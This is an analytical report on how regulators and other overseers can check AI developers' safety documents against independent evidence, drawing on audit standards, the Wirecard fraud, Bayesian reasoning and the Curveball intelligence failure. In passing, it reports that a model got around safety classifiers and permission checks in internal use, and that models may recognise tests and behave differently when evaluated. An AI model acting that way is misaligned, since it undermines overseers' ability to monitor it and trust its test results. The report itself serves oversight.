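# Checking AI developers' safety documents against independent evidence

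## What are AI developers' safety documents, and why check them?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety documents, which their own staff write. A safety document is any document in which a developer states how risky its AI is or how it manages the risk. Regulators, legislators, government buyers and insurers read these documents because they have to make decisions about systems they mostly cannot examine themselves. This report uses "overseer" for anyone who must decide whether to rely on a developer's claims.

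The company that knows the most about a model also gains the most from a favorable assessment of it, which makes oversight difficult. How far an overseer can rely on a safety document alone, and how much independent evidence adds, both depend on exactly what the developer claims and who else could know whether it is true.

### Three kinds of document

A system card is the document a developer issues with a model, reporting tests, safeguards and known problems. The newest card from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers the pair it announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The card for the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos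 5.1, has over 200 pages on weapons knowledge, hacking ability, refusals of harmful requests, honesty and the model's apparent welfare. Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September and was still adding to the card at the end of the month, including a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. That section makes eight numbered claims that together are meant to support its conclusion. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment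 that no one has noticed is very unlikely. The report also covers "Model 2", an unreleased internal model that Anthropic has no plans to ship.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it measures and what it does at each level of risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. One row of its central table covers AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers), access controls and security measures. The next column lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

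AI developers and people outside the companies use these documents to make decisions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level under its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited the rating as the reason for strengthening protections, and the company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. People outside the companies use such documents to decide whether to intervene, buy or insure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, expects many governments to want confidence that a model has been appropriately safety-tested before they allow its deployment. California's frontier AI law, which the report examines, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and leaves verification to government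 bodies.

### Six types of claim

A safety document contains hundreds of statements, and the evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to another. Most of the statements an overseer needs to sort fall into six types.

1. Capability claims are about what a model can do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require.
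2. Safeguard claims are about how well a protection works. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards.
3. Procedure claims are about whether the developer did what it says it did. The September card states that, unless otherwise specified, the results come from the final version of the model and not from an earlier snapshot.
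4. Completeness claims are about whether the account leaves out anything that matters. Developers mostly make them by implication. Claim 7 of the August risk report, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a rare explicit one: it amounts to saying that Anthropic has thought of the important ways in which harm could come about.
5. Internal claims are about what happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot look. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.
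6. Overall-risk claims are verdicts. In the same card Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", where earlier it had said "very low".

The last type depends on all the others. For example, the 0.01% figure supports a verdict of low risk only if the monitoring covered the traffic that matters (a completeness claim) and catches what it is meant to catch (a safeguard claim). Even if every input is right, someone still has to reduce many results to a single verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's long reading of the newest card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the marginal judgements "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers data, the numbers go up a little, and the company decides whether they have crossed a line. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but complains that he cannot tell what higher number on the biology tests would have led to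 a different one.

### Two reasons for checking

Developers have commercial reasons to report favourably. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5.2 includes both a section on safety and alignment and the model's price. An unfavourable finding can also cost developers money, because crossing a threshold in a safety framework means more work. For AI that automates research, Anthropic's policy calls for logs of all critical development activity, ambitious security research projects and an outside review of its risk reports.

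The judgement also looks closest on that threshold. Under the policy, one way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objects, citing an estimate by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the policy's doubling concerns progress in what models can do, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double that progress. Anthropic may well be right, but it wrote the threshold, collected most of the data and made the decision, so an overseer would want somebody else to check a decision this close.

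Developers sometimes publish ratings that make them look worse, despite the incentive not to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, even though it maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the lower one.

The second reason is that developers can make honest mistakes. The clearest case so far is the episode in that article's headline. In May 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was nothing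 for the company's ordinary review to find.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while this was happening, and rated the risk "very low". It later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk its models posed that month as "low". The damage seems to have been slight. An AI model reviewed the contractors' side of the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also inferred that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, which is more useful for an overseer to know than the extent of the damage.

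Developers can also make honest errors because tests become outdated quickly as new systems appear. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could conduct an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with a higher risk tier. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the chance that models recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a developer could report every score truthfully and still be wrong about how its model behaves.

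### Error, omission and deception

A safety document can mislead in three ways. An error is a false statement that the developer believes. An omission leaves out a fact that would have changed the reader's view. In a deception, the developer says something, or leaves something out, in order to make the reader believe something false.

Some errors in safety documents are trivial. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected figures that carried the wrong model's name and a test result attributed to the wrong setting. The February verdict was a serious error. Anthropic had not thought of the unfiltered platforms when it wrote the report, so it was not hiding them from readers.

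Omissions are harder to judge, because every document leaves things out, sometimes for good reason. In September 2026 the office of Greg Casar, a US congressman, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. The letter listed questions that he said the company had failed to answer fully. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. Casar wanted to know which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. His complaint is that readers can't tell what range of testing the three incidents came from, which could be so even if every reported fact is true.

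Deception differs from the other two only in what the developer knew and intended, which the text of a document rarely reveals. Rerunning a test can catch a mistake, but if the developer is trying to mislead, a checker also has to find out whether the company supplied the same model that it sells and the same records that it keeps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of assurance levels for AI audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level, which Brundage and colleagues think is not yet feasible.

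### Why publication does not settle the matter

Brundage and colleagues argue that the public cannot check safety documents for the most advanced systems from published information alone, because many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgement to interpret.

Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting its 2025 pilot risk report, that is, removing confidential material before publication: some passages would have made misuse easier, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR, unlike the public, saw the removed text and could comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and so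 gives less detail on each case. These reasons are sensible, but outside readers still have to take the company's word. In August Anthropic redacted one incident entirely. A Claude model that the company had asked to review the draft described the incident as among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

Readers need expertise even when the text is public. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra card. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's ability rather than missing it. The choice is cautious and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but a reader who overlooks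 it will misread the scores. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Evidence therefore has to reach the overseer by other routes, or evidence channels. There are four main ones outside the developer:

- Outside tests, in which an organisation other than the developer runs its own experiments on the model.
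- Reviews with confidential access, in which outsiders read unpublished material and publish a judgement, as METR did when it concluded, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.
- Public records and witnesses, from court files to people like the outsider whose tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models.
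- Other regulators, which may have examined the same company under their own powers, as the European Commission's AI Office has been able to do since August 2026.

The developer also influences some of these channels. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

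## How do financial auditors rank evidence?

Most of the evidence financial auditors have about a company comes from the company itself. The METR reviewers faced the same difficulty, since they had only Anthropic's own version of its August risk report to go on. In the United States, auditors' basic rules for dealing with this are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies.

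A company pays an auditor to give an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair under an agreed accounting framework. The statements contain many assertions, for example that an asset exists, that a list of debts is complete or that a valuation is right. The auditor collects evidence on each, because proof that an asset exists does not show what it is worth. Sorting a safety document into types of claim is similar and is done for the same reason.

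### Quantity and quality

Under AS 1105, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more when the risk of a misstatement is higher, and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance (whether it bears on the assertion) and reliability (whether the auditor can trust it).

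Better evidence can make up for having less of it, but collecting more of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". Another thousand runs of Anthropic's influence-campaign test, which uses simulated targets, would make the score more precise but no more informative about real people.

Relevance depends partly on which kind of mistake the auditor is looking for. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard on audit evidence, gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. An auditor can check the recorded bills for any that the company does not owe, but has to look at later payments or suppliers' own statements to find bills that were never recorded. Similarly, confirming every detail of the three security incidents that Anthropic reported would not show an overseer whether there were others.

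Timing and level of detail also affect relevance. Even an accurate score from an earlier snapshot of a model may have little bearing on the model that people can buy.

### The general ranking

Paragraph .08 of the American standard ranks evidence by reliability. It consists of four comparisons, which hold "in general":

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
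- Information that the company produces, or passes on in electronic form, is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies, scans or other conversions.

Auditors who use a company's own information have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. Such controls probably matter more for AI than they appear to. While logging was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, an overseer who read the company's logs without asking how it produced them would have taken the missing entries as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

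Auditors question company staff throughout an audit, but under PCAOB rules the answers alone are never enough to support a relevant assertion or a conclusion that a control works. The rule applies whether or not the staff are honest. That seems right, because no one at Anthropic had to lie for its February risk report to overlook the unfiltered platforms.

Watching a procedure, such as staff counting stock in the standard's example, gives better evidence than hearing about it. But the evidence covers only the moment of watching, and people may behave differently when they know an auditor is there. An AI model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one.

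Auditing rules also let an auditor examine only suspicious items, but the auditor can't then project the results to everything else. Anthropic's staff read 62 contractor transcripts that an AI model had flagged, and the reassuring result is good evidence about those 62. Whether it extends to the rest of the exchanges depends on how often the model misses a bad one.

Finally, paragraph .29 applies when one source contradicts another or the auditor doubts that some information is reliable. The auditor must then do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

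### The international version

ISA 500, the international standard, has nearly the same ranking and adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence. It is slightly less strict about questioning staff, which is "ordinarily" not enough alone. It goes further on refusals, because the FRC text counts management's refusal to provide a statement the auditor has requested as evidence. On that view, an overseer should record the questions a developer declines to answer as well as its answers.

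The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is tightening its standard ISA 500. Under the draft released on 5 August (IAASB 2026), auditors would have to "evaluate" relevance and reliability, which they now only have to "consider". The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft would divide reliability into accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility, and auditors would need evidence about the attributes that matter in the case at hand. The draft is open for comment until 15 December, and the IAASB plans to issue the final version in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

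### Outside information that comes through the company

Companies often hand their auditors records that somebody else created, such as purchase orders, shipping documents or cash receipts. These come from outside, but the company has had them in its possession and could have changed them. Paragraph .10A of the American standard, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, sets out what auditors must do with such records when they are electronic:

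1. Find out where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made.
2. Test the information for changes and assess their effect, or test the company's controls over it.

Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), auditors may not need separate tests if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable for the audit.

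An outside evaluator's result in a developer's system card is this kind of evidence. The evaluator produced the result, but the developer chose what to quote and what to leave out, and wrote the surrounding text. Even if the developer does this honestly, readers can come away with a more favourable picture than the evaluator had. An overseer following .10A would get the evaluator's full report and compare it with the system card. The exemption for cases where alteration is only a remote possibility would rarely apply, because summarising a report already changes it.

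Such an evaluator may also not count as an outside source. ISA 500 distinguishes an external information source, whose information suits a broad range of users, from a "management's expert", whose specialist work helps the company prepare its accounts. An organisation can't be both for the same information. An evaluator that a developer commissions to test one model before launch looks more like the expert. AS 1105 has a similar category, and auditors who rely on such a person must assess whether the company can significantly affect the person's judgements through money, contract terms or other ties. An auditor would therefore want to know about Anthropic's right to veto METR's August review, even though Anthropic never used it.

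### Confirmation

Auditors can bypass the company by asking a third party directly. A confirmation is a written reply sent straight to the auditor by a third party who knows the fact in question. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the current American rules, for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by third parties, it requires auditors either to carry out the confirmation procedure or to look directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source.

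The auditor chooses which items to confirm, identifies a third party who knows about them, and exchanges the request and reply with that person directly, because a company handling the letters could intercept or alter them. If a reply goes to the company instead, the auditor has to ask the third party to resend it directly, and treats the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. An answer given only by word of mouth also counts as no answer. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or lacks a signature may have been tampered with. Auditors must also consider what they know about the third party's motives, since an outsider may have its own reasons to mislead.

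The reliability of a third party's confirmation depends partly on how the auditor asks for it. A blank form, on which the third party fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already shows the company's figure, although fewer people return blank forms. Auditors can also ask for a reply only if the third party disagrees. This gives much weaker evidence, which is never sufficient alone, because a third party who doesn't reply may agree or may not have opened the letter. The absence of public objections to a system card is similarly weak evidence.

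Auditors have broken these rules. When the board explained why it rewrote the standard, it cited enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the process (Federal Register, 2023).

### How Wirecard's confirmations failed

Wirecard was a German payments company that became insolvent in June 2020. Its accounts included large sums in Asian escrow accounts, in which a trustee was supposedly holding money on its behalf. Its auditor, EY, did write to the trustee. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), which carries reporting by the Financial Times, reconstructs what happened from documents and from testimony at the criminal trial in Munich:

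1. In February and March 2016 EY asked Citadelle, the trustee in Singapore, to confirm the balances for the whole group. Wirecard's accounts put them at about €150 million.
2. In late March a Citadelle director replied in writing that it had held no money for Wirecard or any subsidiary at the end of 2015. This was the truth.
3. On 29 March EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting wrote back that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely receive a second confirmation.
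4. On the same day Citadelle sent Wirecard an email stating that it did hold the €150 million. It later confirmed this to EY as well.
5. In later years a Wirecard executive, Oliver Bellenhaus, made fake bank statements and balance confirmations for Citadelle to send to EY, as he told the court.

By the last step the paperwork had the right form, since a third party was writing to the auditor, but Wirecard was supplying the words. EY had also received a truthful answer in 2016, and tried to settle the contradiction by asking the company whose accounts were in question. The case illustrates why the American rules exist, though they did not govern this German audit.

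The bank that supposedly held the money was a better source than the trustee. Fortune (2020) reports that this bank, OCBC in Singapore, later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever opened an escrow account there. Critics have faulted EY for not asking OCBC directly. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said it was legally required to rely on the trustee.

KPMG, another accounting firm, came closer in a special investigation that Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned in October 2019. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found around €1 billion of payments into escrow accounts that were documented only by the trustee's confirmations, not by bank statements. KPMG could trace another €85 million through statements from Wirecard's own bank. It found no discrepancy between the confirmations and Wirecard's books, but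 that agreement was very weak evidence because Wirecard's accountants had used the confirmations to write the books.

A new trustee had by then supposedly moved the money to two other banks. In March 2020 a branch employee at one of them told KPMG's investigators that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard, and KPMG then received scans of bank confirmations. KPMG did not accept these as conclusive because it wanted confirmations directly from the neutral departments that handle such requests, which the pandemic had delayed. It concluded that it could not say whether the 2016–2018 revenues existed. Its caution about documents was justified in at least one case, since papers that Wirecard's head of accounting forged in early 2020 reached both KPMG and EY, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

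The problem came to light when EY went to the banks. It asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands to investigate documents that placed over €800 million there (Inquirer Business, *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, 2020). The head of the other bank, BDO, told reporters that a rogue employee had forged officers' signatures and that Wirecard was "not even a depositor" (Fortune, 2020). On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet (*Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed*, 2020). Four days later, its management board said that the money probably did not exist. Germany's audit watchdog later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of public-interest companies (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*).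 The criminal verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

### The rules applied to AI

Most of the audit rules have a fairly natural counterpart for someone reading a safety document.

| Audit rule | Counterpart in AI | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence must be relevant to the assertion | A developer cites tests of an earlier snapshot for the released model | Ask which version the developer tested, and when |
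| Quantity does not make up for poor quality | More runs of a test that is too easy | Ask for a harder test, not a bigger sample |
| A knowledgeable independent source outranks an internal one | An outside evaluator with good access, compared with the developer's own testers | Check what the evaluator knew as well as who paid it |
| Direct evidence outranks indirect | Running or watching a test, compared with reading a summary | Rerun a few of the tests that matter most |
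| Originals outrank copies | Full transcripts and logs, compared with excerpts and averages | Ask for the originals, in confidence if necessary |
| Company information depends on the controls over it | Logs from a developer's internal monitoring | Find out what the monitoring covers and who can switch it off |
| Asking staff is never enough alone | Interviews or staff surveys on how well a safeguard works | Look for records or tests that back up the answers |
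| Outside information that the company supplies needs checking for changes (.10A) | An outside evaluator's result that a developer quotes in its system card | Get the full report from the evaluator and compare |
| A company's influence weakens its specialist's evidence | An evaluator whose contract lets the developer veto publication | Read the contract and ask what the developer changed |
| The auditor controls the confirmation | A written question to an evaluator, cloud provider or affected organisation | Send the question and receive the answer without the developer in between |
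| Contradictions require more work (.29) | An outside score that differs from the developer's | Find out why before relying on either |

### Where the analogy is weak

Confirmation works well for cash because a bank has to know the balance for its own purposes. Outside parties can also confirm some claims about AI. An outside evaluator knows which model it tested and for how long, and an organisation that suffered an intrusion may know what happened on its own systems. But for many internal claims, no such party exists. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, can confirm how often its models got around permission checks in internal use, or how its unreleased Model 2 behaves.

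Auditors, too, sometimes can't find a suitable third party. AS 2310 then directs them to alternative procedures, such as inspecting contracts or later payments. Under ISA 500, an auditor who has no adequate basis for judging an outside source and finds no other sufficient evidence may have a "limitation on scope", and must consider how this affects the audit opinion. Overseers of AI could similarly list the claims that nobody was able to check, which would be more informative than a general assurance that outsiders had looked at the document.

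The other large difference is that "the risk of catastrophic harm is low" is a judgement about the future, so an auditor cannot look it up in a ledger. Auditors do have some experience with forecasts. A bank must estimate how many of its loans will not be repaid, and if it has no history with a type of loan, it may borrow figures from other banks. *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021), staff guidance from the PCAOB, suggests that the auditor then ask whether the loans, borrowers, locations and economic conditions are similar to the bank's own. An AI developer cannot borrow figures in this way, because no institution has a comparable record of losses from catastrophic misalignment.

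The method still partly carries over. When auditors rely on a company's specialist, they examine the data, the significant assumptions and the methods separately. An overseer could do the same with the eight claims behind Anthropic's misalignment rating, and might well find a weak one. This would test the argument for "low", but it would not confirm the rating as a bank confirms a balance. For promises about future conduct, which fill much of a safety framework, the FRC text suggests looking at whether management has carried out its stated intentions before, what reasons it gives and whether it can follow through.

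Auditors also have an accounting framework to measure against, whereas AI has no generally accepted scale on which "low" means the same thing at two companies. It is worth checking whether a developer applied its own definition correctly, but that doesn't show whether the definition is good.

Even within auditing, the ranking is a generalisation. ISA 500 notes "important exceptions", such as an independent source that does not know enough. This exception may well be common in AI. For example, an outside tester with only a week's access to a model and little skill at elicitation (bringing out what a model can do) might report that it can't help design a dangerous virus, while an engineer who has spent months on the model inside the company thinks that it can. The tester is more independent, but the engineer's evidence is more reliable here. An overseer who went by independence alone would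 accept the tester's conclusion, which is the more dangerous one if it is wrong.

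## How much does a second source add?

The audit rules rank kinds of evidence, but they give an overseer no way to work out how far a particular test result should change their mind. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, does this. It is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has a probability of 0.70, the odds on it are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. New evidence changes the odds like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

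The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. So evidence you'd expect to see if a claim were true gives it no support when you'd be just as likely to see it if the claim were false.

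### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a safeguard and an overseer wants to know whether it works. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

The overseer starts with a probability of 0.70 that the safeguard works, perhaps because similar safeguards usually have. The developer then says that it works. The developer would almost certainly say this if it were true (0.95), but might well say it if it were false (0.60), whether from optimism or because its own tests missed the problem. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. This raises the odds from 2.33 to 3.69, and the probability to about 0.79.

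Next, an outside evaluator tests the safeguard, and it passes. A working safeguard passes this test with probability 0.90 and a broken one with probability 0.20, so the pass multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by 4.5. This raises the odds to 16.6 and the probability to about 0.94.

If a second evaluator also reports a pass, and its test is as good as the first and fully independent of it, the odds that the safeguard works rise by another factor of 4.5, to 74.8, a probability of about 0.99. The tests are independent if, once you know whether the safeguard works, knowing the first result doesn't help you predict the second. Independent tests can still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

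Now suppose that the second evaluator used the same method as the first. Its test repeats the first outcome with probability 0.8, and gives a fresh result only the rest of the time. Since the first test was a pass, the chance of a second pass is:

- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.98 if the safeguard works
- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.84 if it doesn't

The ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.17 (0.98 ÷ 0.84). The odds rise only from 16.6 to 19.4, and the probability rises to about 0.95.

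| Evidence | Probability if the safeguard works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Overseer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.70 |
| Developer says it works | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Outside test passes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| Second test passes, fully independent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Second test passes, same method | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.17 | 0.95 |

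The last two rows are alternatives for the second test. After the first test, the chance that the safeguard is broken is 5.7%. An independent second test lowers it to 1.3%, but one that reuses the first test's method lowers it only to 4.9%. It would take about ten such repeats to match one independent test. The difference is larger for a sceptical overseer who starts with 0.30 confidence that the safeguard works. The first outside test would raise that confidence to 0.75, and the second would raise it to 0.93 if independent or 0.78 if it reused the method.

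If the second test fails, the failure is new evidence, because a test that merely repeated the first outcome would have passed. In this example, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 whether or not the two tests share a method, and it lowers the overseer's probability from 0.94 to about 0.68. An overseer should therefore take disagreement between tests seriously even when they share a method, although agreement between such tests is weak confirmation.

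### Good news and bad news from the same developer

The developer's statement that the safeguard worked added little because the developer would probably have said so even if it hadn't. A statement that the safeguard did not work would have been much stronger evidence. On the same numbers, and assuming that the developer must say one or the other, it would say this with probability 0.05 if the safeguard worked and 0.40 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is one eighth, which lowers the overseer's probability that the safeguard worked from 0.70 to about 0.23.

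Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can also agree because they share an interest. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker gives the example of civil wars in *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how intelligence services should use human sources. The losing side wants foreign help, so its members tend to say that the enemy is weak and that an invading army would win easily. Israel's Mossad relied on such sources in Lebanon before the 1982 invasion. A tenth witness with the same interest adds almost no evidence. The same is true of a fifth developer who, like the other four, opposes a costly rule and describes the risk it addresses as small.

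By this reasoning, Anthropic's disclosure that its biological-weapon filters had been off for contractors deserves more weight than most of what a safety document contains. But an admission may not be against the developer's interest. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is powerful. In other cases, the developer may know that the story is about to come out anyway.

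A developer's candour about one thing also doesn't show that its other claims are true. Tucker points out that an adversary can build analysts' trust with true but unimportant reports before passing on one important falsehood. The same problem arises without any deceit if an overseer scores a developer on its overall record of accuracy.

### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence analysts have a system meant to keep trust in a source apart from belief in what it reports. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each report a letter and a number:

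- The letter grades the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). F means that nobody can judge, for instance because the source is new.
- The number grades the content, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). 6 means that nobody can judge whether it is true.

Intelligence analysts grade a source's reliability with a letter and its information with a number, so a normally reliable source can bring an improbable story (B5), and a known liar can say something that others have confirmed (E1). Under NATO's 2003 criteria, an analyst could give a 1 only if it was certain that the report came from a different source than the existing information. An overseer could grade safety documents the same way. A developer with a good record might get a B, but its figure for how often its models got around internal permission checks would get a 6 (truth cannot be judged) if nobody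 outside the company had anything to compare it with.

Analysts struggle to keep the two grades separate. Early research on the system found they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests the letter influenced the number. People also differ in how they read the codes. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed reports with various grades to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Both groups thought an improbable report from a completely reliable source was about as likely to be accurate as a confirmed report from an unreliable one. That seems wrong if "confirmed" means that independent sources agree, because then the claim no longer depends on the unreliable source.

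Tucker's more basic objection is that the system has no step for combining its two grades. The letter is roughly a judgement about how likely the source is to report correctly, and the number is roughly a prior probability. The system also puts agreement between independent sources on the same scale as prior plausibility, although agreement is new evidence that should change the prior. I think the objection is right about the arithmetic, but the grades are still a useful reminder to ask both how reliable the source is and how plausible the claim is.

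### Curveball: a hundred reports from one man

The best-known case of one source looking like many involves an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a Los Angeles Times article, describes his story as in many ways the centrepiece of an official US commission's 2005 report on the failures of intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

Curveball defected to Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units. The Germans did not give the Americans direct access to him, but they passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a US military intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. In October 2002, American agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile units to multiple sources.

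Investigators found no such units after the war. Curveball claimed he was at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, it concluded that he had made up his story.

Analysts did think they had corroboration. It included:

- Three other human sources, with one report each. One later recanted. US military intelligence had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission found problems with all three.
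- Satellite images of the places he described. A CIA officer objected that these showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work.
- American contractors' finding that his design for a mobile unit would work. A chemical engineer could presumably describe a workable design whether or not anyone had built it.
- Two trailers that troops found in 2003. Curveball looked at photographs and recognised components, so he was vouching for the evidence that was supposed to vouch for him. Investigators later decided that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

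Most of this evidence would have looked much the same if he were lying, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Analysts also explained away the evidence against him. When images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When years of UN searches found no mobile units, the CIA took this to mean Iraq had hidden them well.

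Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball himself. The military service that distributed his reports thought its job was only to pass them on. It left validation to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. A CIA division chief heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other streams of reporting. Overseers of AI could just as easily assume that a widely cited safety document has other evidence behind it.

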